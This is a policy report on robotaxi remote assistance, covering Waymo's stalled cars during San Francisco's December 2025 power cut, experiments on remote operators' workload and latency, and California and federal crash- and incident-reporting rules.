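*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the CPUC on behalf of the city's transport, police, fire and emergency departments, reports that the city logged 42 separate incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved Waymo cars that blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension stopped new trips but did not immediately clear the cars already on the streets.

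SFMTA cautioned that city staff keep these records to run emergency services and cannot easily separate the effect of the cars from the effect of the power cut. Emergency dispatchers took 3,978 calls that day, against an average of 2,785, and most of them had nothing to do with driverless cars. The agency also believes it undercounted the incidents, because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

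Fire department records identify three cases in which Waymo cars got in the way:

- At 2:20 pm, the first crew to reach the burning substation that had caused the power cut found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters moved it to make room for other crews.
- At 5:14 pm, dispatchers sent out an ambulance, which then met a disabled Waymo car. It arrived 40 minutes late.
- After 5:32 pm, a Waymo car completely blocked a street near a fire in Chinatown and held up one of the crews. A dispatcher who called Waymo at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later.

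The first case came more than two hours before the surge in requests, so a shortage of remote assistants does not explain all three. In the other two, emergency workers were trying to reach Waymo just as its staff were falling behind. Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline.

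The hotline had failed before. According to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes during an emergency on 8 June 2025 without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

Waymo and the city disagree about how often first responders had to move stalled cars. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) quotes a Waymo representative who told the CPUC in January that stalled vehicles had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". Waymo later said it knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city counted at least four such incidents. SFCTA wrote that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled, but it appears to have confused the number of cars with the number of stops, since Waymo's 829 cars in the area made 1,593 stops. In at least 63 cases,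 people had to retrieve a car in person, which remote assistants could not have done regardless of their number.

Carnegie Mellon professor Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, because too many cars had needed help at the same time. That fairly describes the backlog, although the software had created the demand by requiring confirmation. Waymo has since worked on both the backlog and the demand. It described an alert for surges and blackout marking to the CPUC, and told the hearing that it had also given hotline staff more training and introduced a way to handle the most urgent problems first. Sam Cooper of Waymo admitted that the company "did not perform well" that day and said it now keeps a line open for large-scale events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

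Marking a blacked-out area should reduce the number of requests cars send in the next power cut, but it would help less in an earthquake, when roads may be blocked and mobile networks may fail. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Extra staff would help in a wider range of emergencies, but Waymo would not tell the supervisors when it would increase its response capacity.

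San Francisco asked the CPUC to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. In response to the commission's questions, Waymo said the power cut had raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules. The commission was already considering Waymo's request to expand to more of California. San Diego's public transport agency objected to the expansion, partly because Waymo cars might block its buses and trams as they had in San Francisco.

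The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) sets no minimum number of remote assistants and no limit on how long a car may wait for one. In May, the commission's staff asked Waymo how it protects passengers during major disruptions. Waymo described its response teams, how it limits the disruption and how it would keep passengers informed. The staff approved Waymo's expansion on 14 August. They found that San Diego's objections were outside the review and that safe operation on the road was a matter for the DMV.

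## Experiments on people who supervise vehicles from a distance

Whether one assistant can cover 43 vehicles depends partly on how quickly people understand an unfamiliar street and how many mistakes they make when several vehicles need help at once. The companies could measure both from their own records but publish neither, so outsiders rely on university experiments. Most of these are small, and few test remote assistance as the companies do it.

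### How long it takes to understand a scene

A remote assistant usually sees a street for the first time when a request for help arrives. Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, describes operators who join with "zero prior awareness of the situation" and must work from second-hand, degraded images. They lack situation awareness, which psychologists define as noticing what matters in a scene, understanding it and predicting what will happen next.

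Some of the most realistic timings come from a 40-tonne automated truck on a delivery route in north-east England. *Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024) compared how quickly remote drivers responded when they had been watching the truck continuously and when they had been reading from a tablet. At set points, the truck needed a person to decide whether it should proceed, or to take over the driving. The remote drivers took an average of 6.1 seconds to decide when they had been watching and 10.3 seconds when they had been reading.

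Readers decided later than watchers only because they took longer to first react. Readers took 8.2 seconds to move a hand or speak, partly because they had to put the tablet down, while watchers took 2.9 seconds. After that, readers needed about two more seconds to decide and watchers about three.

A remote assistant waiting for requests has free hands, as the watchers did, but unlike them has not been following the scene. Six seconds may therefore be too short for a difficult question, though checking whether a cabin is empty could take less time. Estimates for people inside cars are similar. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite earlier findings that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness, and a UK government report gives a range of 3 to 20 seconds.

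In one of Mutzenich's experiments, participants understood a driving scene less well when the screen also showed a rear view. In another, participants made faster and more accurate decisions with a head-mounted display than with an ordinary screen.

### Watching several vehicles at once

Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University asked 24 people to watch three, five, seven and nine simulated cars in separate 15-minute sessions. Participants looked for stuck cars and handed them to an imaginary colleague instead of solving the problem themselves. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), the researchers reported that situation awareness was best with five cars and monitoring with five to seven. Earlier estimates had ranged from two to twelve cars. People watching only three cars often stepped in unnecessarily.

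The results for nine cars are less clear. According to the paper's abstract, people could handle a temporary surge to nine without significantly worse performance, but Coventry University's press release *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) says performance "dropped considerably". The press release also gives an average response time of 13 seconds.

The limit probably depends on how eventful the experiment was. Each car got into a situation where it might need help about once every ten minutes, so someone watching nine cars faced almost one a minute. One person might be able to watch more cars in a fleet with fewer such situations, although boredom could then become the problem.

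### Fan-out, or how many robots one person can manage

The Coventry result does not show that 43 vehicles per assistant is too many, because Waymo's assistants answer requests and do not watch cars continuously. Roboticists have a measure that fits their work better. "Fan-out" is the number of robots one person can manage, and it depends on how long a robot can be left alone (neglect time) and how long each interaction takes:

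Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

While one robot works alone, the person has time to help several others. The formula adds one to count the robot the person is currently helping.

Suppose a taxi drives for 14 minutes, or 840 seconds, between requests, and an assistant takes 20 seconds to handle each one. The fan-out, or the number of taxis one assistant can handle, is 840 ÷ 20 + 1, or 43. If the assistant needs another ten seconds to understand each scene, the fan-out falls to 29. These inputs are illustrative because Waymo does not publish its own figures. The formula gives an upper limit, since it assumes that requests arrive exactly when the assistant becomes free and that the assistant never rests.

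Better automation lets one person supervise more vehicles because each vehicle can be left alone for longer (its "neglect time") and needs shorter interactions. *Teleoperation system for multiple robots with intuitive hand recognition interface* timed 11 operators who each directed three robots. The first operator listed was busy for 21 of 221 seconds when the robots navigated automatically, and for 435 of 465 seconds when guiding them manually.

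The fan-out formula does not suit continuous monitoring, because a car that needs constant watching has almost no neglect time. The formula would give a limit of about one car per monitor, yet people can glance between several screens. A regulator therefore cannot apply the Coventry limit of five to seven to remote assistants, or use Waymo's ratio to argue that one person can monitor 43 cars.

### When requests arrive together

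In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) gave 23 novices one to four requests at once, each from a simulated car that needed guidance through motorway roadworks. Participants had two minutes to deal with all of them. They chose from paths suggested by the car, clicked a series of points or drew a path with the mouse. The software handled speed and collision avoidance.

People missed more requests as the number of requests rose, and the increase was steepest when they had to draw. Their workload scores, on a 20-point scale, rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four. The cars also strayed about a quarter further from the centre of their lanes with four requests than with one, after adjusting for how far each car had travelled.

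How people gave advice mattered almost as much as the number of cars. Average workload was 6.1 when people chose a suggested path and 9.7 when they drew one. May Mobility and Motional already let assistants approve a vehicle's own plan, which may allow each assistant to handle more requests. A legal cap on vehicles per assistant would not reflect this difference unless it also depended on the tools they use.

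Two minutes of pressure is still very different from the backlog during San Francisco's power cut, which lasted for hours. Iowa State University's *NAVI Research Poster* (2025) noted that researchers had studied queues and people separately, but not how queues affect the people serving them. The university's pilot had two participants.

### Automation complacency

People who supervise a reliable automatic system tend to check it less carefully and may accept its output even when it is wrong. Researchers call this automation complacency. The 2023 review *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* warns that drivers can rely too heavily on automation and disengage from driving. Greater reliability can make this worse, because people who almost never see a fault have little reason to keep looking for one.

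Assistants who only answer requests don't have to watch uneventful video for hours, because the car signals when it needs help. But if the car's software misreads a street with high confidence, it sends no request, and nobody is watching to catch the error. Assistants can also become complacent about the requests they do answer. If a car's suggested path has been right a thousand times, an assistant whose employer measures response times may approve the next one without looking closely.

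The Coventry experiment gives some evidence of how much people rely on a car's messages. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) reported that participants intervened 92% of the time when a car requested help and held back 94% of the time when it did not. Relying on the messages makes sense if they are usually right, but these percentages do not show how often people would catch a false one.

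Participants also intervened when cars did not need help. The longer a car stood still, the more likely they were to intervene, whether or not there was a problem, and more than half of their unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out. People also intervened more often when the screen did not show its usual amber warning for a stationary car. The researchers had expected them to miss more problems without the warning, and attributed the result to an urge to act when uncertain. Complacency may take hours of quiet to develop, so a busy fifteen-minute session might not reveal it.

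### Delay in remote driving

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey took its figure of 300 milliseconds from a 2019 simulator study by Neumeier and colleagues. Twenty-eight people drove with delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds in tasks that included parking, a double curve and a course marked with pylons. According to the summary in *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), a delay of 150 milliseconds made no significant difference. At 300 milliseconds people drove clearly worse, especially around the pylons, though they often coped in simple or slow tasks.

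That result does not make 300 milliseconds a sharp boundary between safe and dangerous delays. In slides for the talk *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks*, Neumeier (2019) called a delay of 300 milliseconds tolerable, based on a user study. Allowing 50 milliseconds for sensors and actuators left 250 for the network.

Later experiments broadly support the finding that people can adapt to short delays. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025), 29 students drove through a simulated city with pedestrians, traffic lights and overtaking. A delay of 150 milliseconds did not significantly worsen their driving or raise their workload compared with 50 milliseconds. Lim, Hwang and colleagues tested 20 people at delays from 0 to 900 milliseconds and found that performance held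 steady up to 300.

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested longer delays on 25 people. They added 100 or 300 milliseconds to a simulator that already took about 413 milliseconds to show the effect of a steering command, for totals of roughly 500 and 700 milliseconds. Average speed at the longest delay stayed within 2 km/h of the best condition when the video was reasonably clear, but the researchers could not show this for poor video.

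Average speed is a weak measure of safety. People made more steering corrections at the longer delay, and their estimated crash rate was 2.3 times as high. Crashes were so rare that the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 7.55 times, which is compatible with a modest fall or a very large increase. The finding about strain is hard to rely on because the paper reports that heart rate rose with delay, but its table shows longer gaps between heartbeats, which would mean a slower pulse.

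These studies also measure delay differently. An "added" 300 milliseconds may come on top of a simulator's own delay, while the delays that companies gave Markey cover only one direction. A remote driver has to wait for the video to arrive, the command to travel back and the wheels to turn. On a real vehicle, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) measured delays of up to 750 milliseconds in carrying out steering commands, and judged the system safe only below 20 km/h, or about 12 mph. In 750 milliseconds, a car covers more than three metres at 10 mph, Tesla's limit for remote driving, and ten metres at 30 mph.

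### Is advice less sensitive to delay?

Companies argue that delay matters much less when staff only advise, because the ADS still brakes and steers. Zoox told Markey that even if an assistant's information were "stale", the car would not act on guidance that conflicted with reality.

The argument is plausible, but these experiments do not test it directly. Colley and colleagues made the same argument about remote assistance but deliberately left delay out of their experiment. The closest evidence is a 2006 study by Luck and colleagues of ground robots with different degrees of autonomy, which Trautmannsheimer and colleagues also summarise. Longer delays made people slower to finish but did not significantly affect how well the robots drove.

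As the companies can also point out, people usually take far longer to think than the network takes to carry a message, and the advice goes out of date while they think. In the ten seconds an assistant might spend studying a scene, a cyclist at 15 mph would cover about 67 metres, so the ADS has to check the advice against the current scene however fast the connection is.

The ADS can make that check if the cyclist is now in its path. If it sent a question because it could not interpret the scene, it may be much less able to check the answer. It could accept a mistaken answer about a school bus, like the one a Waymo car acted on, even if there were no delay. The companies are therefore probably right that a few hundred milliseconds matter less for advice than for control, but this is little evidence of how often the advice is wrong.

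### Students in short sessions, staff on long shifts

Most participants in these simulator studies were young adults with little or no training in the work. Colley's volunteers had an average age of 24 and no experience of remote control, and each session lasted about 80 minutes. Remote assistants train for weeks and see the same kinds of question every day, so they are probably faster and more accurate than the participants. They also work shifts of up to twelve hours, some at night, and an experiment lasting an hour or two cannot show how fatigue affects them. It is therefore unclear from these studies whether the benefits of training outweigh the effects of fatigue.

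Participants in a simulator also know that they cannot hurt anyone, which may make them more careless or less nervous than they would be at work. The truck trial in England avoided this problem, but it had a test driver on board, and few trained remote drivers were available to recruit. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) had 14 participants, 12 of them with extensive experience of operating unmanned ground vehicles remotely, but tested its command-based interface with them over Zoom.

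Researchers at NC State University (2026) say it is still an open question how many vehicles one operator can monitor safely. They propose giving operators more information before a problem occurs, to help operators anticipate it, but have not yet tested the idea. For remote assistance, companies could provide much of the missing evidence without a new experiment. Waymo, for example, could compare its assistants' accuracy and speed between the first and last hours of a shift, and between quiet and busy periods.

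## California's disengagement reports and what replaced them

For about a decade, California required companies testing autonomous vehicles on its roads to report disengagements, the times a vehicle left autonomous mode because of a failure or a safety concern. In April 2026 the state replaced these reports with ones on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, and expanded the reporting requirements for collisions and mileage. Neither the old reports nor the new ones show how often remote assistants help a vehicle, although people have sometimes read the old figures that way.

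### What companies had to report

Section 227.50 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, required every company with a testing permit, whether or not its cars had test drivers, to send the DMV a list of its disengagements and the miles it had driven in autonomous mode once a year. The section defined a disengagement as a "deactivation of the autonomous mode" after the technology failed, or when safe operation required someone to take over.

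Disengagements included a test driver taking the wheel because the software had crashed or because the car was drifting towards a cyclist. Switching to manual control to park for lunch did not have to be reported.

Journalists and companies divided miles by disengagements to produce a score, which the rule did not require, and the press ranked companies by it. Waymo reported 21 disengagements over more than 600,000 miles for 2020, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. At 600,000 miles, that is about 28,600 miles per disengagement.

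A count as small as 21 can vary a lot by chance. If disengagements happen at random around a steady average, a year with 21 is consistent with a true average of anywhere from 13 to 32, using a 95% confidence interval. Waymo's underlying rate could therefore have been anywhere from one disengagement every 19,000 miles to one every 46,000. Small companies' records were even less informative. A car that needs a takeover every 670 miles on average would still have about a one in twenty chance of driving 2,000 miles without a disengagement.

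### Why the ranking misled

Each company decided for itself which takeovers counted. Test drivers often act before anything has gone wrong, and two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether safe operation had required the takeover. In its reasons for dropping the measure, the California DMV described the rule more broadly than it was written, saying that companies had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". A company that worked from that description would have reported many more disengagements than one that followed the text. During an earlier rulemaking, a commenter had urged the DMV to give companies more direction so that their reports would be more specific and consistent.

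Scores also depended on where a company tested. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles with identical software, which needs a takeover every 20,000 miles in quiet suburbs and every 1,000 miles downtown. The company that does 90% of its driving in the suburbs can expect 14.5 disengagements, or one about every 6,900 miles. The one that does 90% downtown can expect 90.5, or one about every 1,100 miles. The first company's score is about six times better, although the second has probably learned more from its testing.

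Cautious test drivers also lowered a company's score. A driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble will sometimes interrupt a car that would have managed without help, while one who waits records fewer disengagements but creates more danger. Using the ranking to judge safety therefore gave companies a reason to tell their drivers to wait.

The reports also covered a shrinking share of the vehicles the public rode in. Only companies' testing permits required the reports, so a company did not have to report disengagements from its deployed service. A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–24 session would have extended the requirement to deployed vehicles from July 2025.

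Some critics thought the state should not collect the data at all. The RSI Coalition (2017) told the DMV that disengagement reports were unrelated to safe operation and beyond the department's authority. The reports did have some bearing on safety, since some takeovers prevented crashes, but the total was flawed because it also counted takeovers that prevented nothing.

### Waymo's 21 disengagements and the former worker

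In 2021 an anonymous former Waymo remote operator reportedly said he had to "disengage" the driving system and intervene about 30 times a day. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, citing Reuters, compared this account with Waymo's total of 21 disengagements for all of 2020 and said the reason for the gap was unclear.

The two figures may describe different events. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for its driverless testing rules defined autonomous mode as when the technology performs the driving task, "with or without a natural person actively supervising". A car that acts on a remote assistant's advice still does all the driving, so it stays in autonomous mode. An assistant could help in this way 30 times a day without causing a reportable disengagement.

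Thirty interventions a day would be an unremarkable workload for a remote assistant. Waymo's reported mileage for 2020 comes to about 1,640 miles a day. If the worker had been the only person helping those cars, the cars would have needed help about every 55 miles. With ten such workers, they would have needed it about every 5.5 miles, close to the four to five miles that Cruise gave for its own cars in 2023. Some or all of the interventions may also have taken place outside California. Waymo was already running a taxi service in Arizona, where section 227.50 did not apply.

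The word "disengage" is harder to explain. If the worker meant that cars left autonomous mode because they had failed or become unsafe, and this happened during testing in California, Waymo should have reported it. Markey's letter does not include the dates or location of his work, or whether the cars had test drivers. Waymo's logs could show what he did, but the company has not published them.

The gap therefore suggests mainly that miles per disengagement was the wrong measure of how much remote help the cars needed, because a company could report 28,600 miles per disengagement and still have people advising its cars all day. It is weak evidence that Waymo under-reported.

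### What the 2026 rules require

The new regulation sets out the duties for testing in Article 3.7, in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* of 2026, and those for deployed vehicles in Article 3.8, in a companion DMV document with the same title.

| Report | During testing | In deployed service |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly, when a test driver takes over because of one | Quarterly, but only for Level 3 vehicles, when the person in the seat takes over |
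| Immobilisations | Monthly, for driverless testing | Quarterly, for Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | Monthly | No routine report |
| Collisions | The company's federal crash report, on the federal timetable | The same |
| Miles in autonomous mode | Monthly, for each vehicle | Quarterly, for each vehicle |

The regulation took effect on 28 April 2026, according to TÜV Rheinland's *USA – Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies had 120 days to prepare for the new monthly reports, which puts the start at 26 August. September was the first full month, and most of its reports were due on 15 October. The 120-day delay did not apply to collision reporting. For deployed vehicles, the first full quarter ran from July to September, with reports due on 30 September.

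Companies must file even when they have nothing to list, so the DMV can tell a month without incidents from a missing report. The reporting sections do not require the DMV to publish the reports. Companies may redact trade secrets, and the public may be able to obtain the redacted version under the state's public records law.

#### System failures

A system failure is a malfunction, in the ADS or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the ADS from reliably doing its share of the driving. The company must report the failure if a test driver takes over in response. Each entry gives the time, the location to within about 11 metres and a cause, such as a software problem, roadworks or a lost connection. The company must also explain what happened in language a non-technical reader can follow.

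The rule closes one loophole by requiring companies to report every such failure "irrespective of the results of simulations". A company must report a failure even if a later simulation shows that the car would probably have missed the pedestrian.

But companies still have to decide what counts. Suppose a test driver brakes because the car is about to pull out in front of a cyclist. The sensors and software are running normally, but the software has misjudged the cyclist's speed. The old rule counted this as a disengagement because safe operation required the driver to take over. Under the new rule, the company must decide whether a misjudgement is a malfunction. The definition includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", which arguably covers this one, but a company could respond that the system was performing as designed.

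The California DMV made this change at the industry's urging. Its April 2025 draft had kept disengagement reports, but companies objected that these overlapped with the reports on system failures and immobilisations, and were the least connected to safety because many takeovers were routine. The DMV agreed, and said in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* that the replacement would avoid "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations" and give it a better view of critical situations.

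The companies were right that routine takeovers cluttered the old data, but dropping precautionary takeovers also removes some near misses. A driver who acts early cannot always know whether the takeover prevented a crash. The new definition also makes new counts incomparable with the long series of earlier annual figures, so a lower count in 2027 than in 2025 would not show that a company's cars had improved.

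#### Immobilised vehicles

An immobilisation occurs when a driverless vehicle stops in an active travel lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either in person or remotely. The company must report how many minutes the vehicle stood there before someone drove it, what staff tried first and how they moved it. It must also report whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire or police station, interfered with an emergency scene, or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's vehicles became stuck within 50 metres of each other.

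San Francisco's agencies had to piece together much of this information themselves after the December 2025 power cut. Six months earlier, SFMTA (2025) and the city's police and fire departments had welcomed the first draft's plans for crash and immobilisation reports.

Some commenters asked the California DMV to merge reports of minimal risk conditions into the immobilisation reports, and it did. A company has to report an immobilisation only if the car is in a travel lane. A car that loses a sensor and pulls over to the kerb has reached a minimal risk condition, but the company does not have to report it as an immobilisation. The reports therefore focus on cars that block traffic and do not count how often the ADS could not finish a trip.

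#### Hard braking

During testing, a company must report when the ADS brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second. A car that slows from 35 to 28 mph in half a second would qualify. The rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

The report includes the type of object that triggered the braking, its distance and how fast the car was closing on it. One permitted answer is "no recognized object", which should help the DMV find cars that brake for things that are not there. Such stops give a driver following close behind little warning.

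The department narrowed the duty to report hard braking during the consultation. It agreed that a lower threshold could capture sensible braking and mislead the public about safety, and it limited the reports to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there. It also dropped a requirement for companies applying to deploy to explain every contributing factor, since they would have had to review each event by hand. These are fair reasons, but limiting reports to faster roads excludes many residential and city-centre streets, where a sudden stop may be the only sign that a car noticed a pedestrian late. Deployed robotaxis have no routine duty to report hard braking on any road.

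#### Collisions and miles

For collisions in California, companies send the DMV the same report they give NHTSA, and they must keep doing so even if the federal government withdraws its order. The DMV can also ask for video and sensor data from the 30 seconds before a crash, and companies must keep the sensor data for three years.

The DMV can use the mileage reports to turn every other count into a rate per mile. Ten immobilisations would be alarming in 10,000 miles but might not be in a million. Because the reporting duty now covers deployed vehicles, the DMV can calculate an immobilisation rate for commercial robotaxis, which it could not do from the old disengagement reports.

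### How much the new reports show about remote help

When the California DMV announced the rules, it said they would enhance transparency and focus on "new safety metrics". The rules give the department a regular record of stopped cars that remote assistants could not get moving again. They provide almost no information on stops that assistants resolved, because those do not count as immobilisations.

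During San Francisco's power cut, people had to retrieve Waymo's cars after only about 4% of the long stops. The new report would cover those stops only if the cars were in travel lanes, and it would omit the other 96%, including every car that drove away once an assistant had answered.

The definition also makes companies hard to compare. If a stuck car needs a remote driver to steer it out of a lane, the company must report an immobilisation. If a remote assistant suggests a path and the ADS follows it, the company has nothing to report, even though that car was also stuck and needed a person's help. Yet the reporting form lists a remote assistant's command among the ways a vehicle may have left the lane. A stop that ended that way does not seem to meet the definition, so companies may again differ over what to include.

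The DMV will get some information about remote assistance from permit applications. A company that wants to operate without test drivers must describe what triggers a request for assistance, how quickly staff respond, and the average and maximum delays on the connection. The application covers how the system should work and does not require a running count of requests. The department can also demand details of any incident it already knows about.

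The DMV could calculate the rates that Markey requested if it added a count of answered requests to the mileage it already collects.

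## Federal crash reports and the crash rates drawn from them

The main national record of driverless crashes comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required certain companies to report crashes since 2021. In draft comments, AAMVA, the association of American and Canadian motor vehicle administrators, called the order the only mechanism of its kind now operating.

NHTSA wrote the order to help it find defects. Companies and researchers also use the reports to calculate crash rates, which requires mileage data that NHTSA does not collect.

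### Which crashes companies must report

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to the companies NHTSA names in it, which number 106 according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. They include carmakers, robotaxi operators, truck developers, and makers of chips and software. Private owners have no duty to report.

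The order covers a crash if an ADS or a Level 2 system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash through the end of the crash. This includes crashes where the system handed back control, or the driver took the wheel, shortly before impact. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts.

A company may have to report a crash even if its automated vehicle did not touch anything. For example, when a robotaxi brakes sharply and a van swerves around it into a cyclist, the robotaxi company must report the crash if anyone alleges that its car contributed.

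| What happened | Vehicle with an ADS | Vehicle with a Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user, or an airbag deployed | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing, with none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
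| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

"Vulnerable road users" include pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and people in wheelchairs. The deadlines start when the company has "notice" of the crash, which means any information about it from any source, such as vehicle data, a lawsuit or a news story. The company must report even if it has not verified the information.

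A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA can also ask the Department of Justice to sue for the missing information.

### A scraped bollard and an injured cyclist

Suppose a robotaxi reverses into a bollard on 4 September 2026 and does $400 of damage. No other vehicle was involved, so the company must report the crash by 15 October. If a delivery van had bumped into the stationary robotaxi and done the same damage, the company would not have to report it. It would have to report the bump if the damage exceeded $1,000, which could easily happen if the van broke one of the robotaxi's expensive sensors. If the robotaxi were instead a privately owned car using a Level 2 system, none of these crashes would require a report.

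On the same day, another robotaxi turns across a cyclist's path and knocks the cyclist down. The car alerts the company immediately, so the report is due by Wednesday 9 September. Neither the weekend nor the Labor Day holiday extends the deadline. The first report may list the injuries as unknown. If the company learns on 20 September that the cyclist has died, it must file an update by 15 October.

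But the company does not have to find out what happened to the cyclist. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the data, companies must pass on new information but need not take further steps to gather it.

### How the order changed between 2021 and 2026

Before the order, NHTSA relied partly on quarterly "early warning" reports from manufacturers. These covered a death or injury only if someone had alleged a defect, and they did not identify vehicles with automated systems.

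NHTSA served the original order on 108 companies on 29 June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order was to last three years, and Jones Day's *Hands Off No More* (2021) put the maximum penalty at about $115 million. That August the agency moved the reports to a web portal but did not change which crashes companies had to report.

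The 2023 amendment gave companies five days, instead of one, to report a crash that led only to a tow-away or an airbag deployment. Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, wrote that the industry had wanted the longer deadline from early on. The amendment also extended reporting to failed attempts to engage a system, and formally required monthly reports even from companies with nothing to report.

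In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring companies to file a monthly report when they had nothing to report, which makes it harder to distinguish a company with no crashes from one that failed to file. California's new rules take the opposite approach. NHTSA also introduced the $1,000 threshold, stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes that led only to a tow-away, and usually let one company report for all those involved.

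The same amendment extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. Under the old rule, the report on the injured cyclist would have been due on Saturday 5 September. NHTSA explained that the one-day deadline required companies to keep staff available every weekend, while its own follow-up often began several days later. It also said that most companies contacted it directly after a noteworthy crash. The extra four days probably made little difference to investigators in those cases, but mandatory reporting matters most when a company is reluctant to contact the agency.

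In 2026 NHTSA had to renew its permission to collect the reports. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to approve such collections, and OMB's last three-year approval dated from March 2023. NHTSA received 14 comments on the renewal, four of them from one person. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published on 26 May, NHTSA kept the order unchanged and asked OMB to approve three more years of collection.

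It is unclear whether OMB has approved the request. Under the Act, nobody has to respond to a federal information request that lacks a valid OMB number. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation, which a future administration would find harder to withdraw.

### What the reports leave out

The data contain no mileage or fleet sizes. NHTSA calls the order an early-warning mechanism and says it was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can ask for mileage when it investigates a particular company.

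The agency expects about 5,425 reports of ADS crashes a year and 3,704 of Level 2 crashes, although millions of cars have Level 2 systems and only a few thousand are robotaxis. These totals cannot be used to compare the safety of the two technologies, because robotaxi companies must report minor crashes that Level 2 manufacturers do not have to report, and each robotaxi probably drives much farther in a year than a private car.

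Manufacturers also differ in how many of their crashes they hear about. A robotaxi company owns its cars and receives their data, so it normally learns of a crash immediately. The manufacturer of a privately owned Level 2 car may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. A manufacturer with good data connections can therefore appear to have a worse crash record than one whose cars send it little data.

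One crash can appear several times in NHTSA's data, because a company updated its report or because two companies filed reports with different information. The agency assigns each incident an identifier so that users can match the entries, but the match can fail if a vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong. Some companies have also reported a Level 2 system as an ADS, or an ADS as a Level 2 system.

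The order does not require companies to report near misses. A company need not report that its robotaxi passed a stopped school bus without touching anyone, although such incidents in Austin led to two federal investigations and a recall. NHTSA rejected requests to add near misses because of the extra work for companies. Other commenters wanted independent verification of the reports, but the agency thought this would delay them, so it compares the reports with police records, news coverage and consumer complaints instead. These checks should work well for a crash that injured someone, but poorly for a minor one that only the company knows about, such as a scraped bollard.

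### Underreporting and the case for a lighter order

Consumer Reports, a non-profit group that tests products, supports the order. But in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), it said that many companies had "drastically underreported" crashes and that the June 2025 changes did nothing about the underreporting.

Consumer Reports (2026) blamed the order's reliance on "notice", under which a company must report the crashes it hears about but need not set up a system to detect them. It cited two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the data link to send crash information. According to the NTSB's investigation, Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash from the investigators a month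 later.

Consumer Reports proposed that companies technically able to monitor their vehicles should be required to identify those vehicles' crashes. NHTSA replied that its definition of notice already covers information from any source. That definition does not solve the problem, since Ford had no information from any source for two weeks. The problem is much smaller for robotaxis, because their operators have the data and a commercial reason to know where a damaged car is.

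The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' group, argued for less reporting. It wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order, along with ADS crashes that cause under $1,000 of damage. It also wanted deadlines counted in business days and a window of five seconds before the crash, as in a United Nations rule, instead of 30 seconds.

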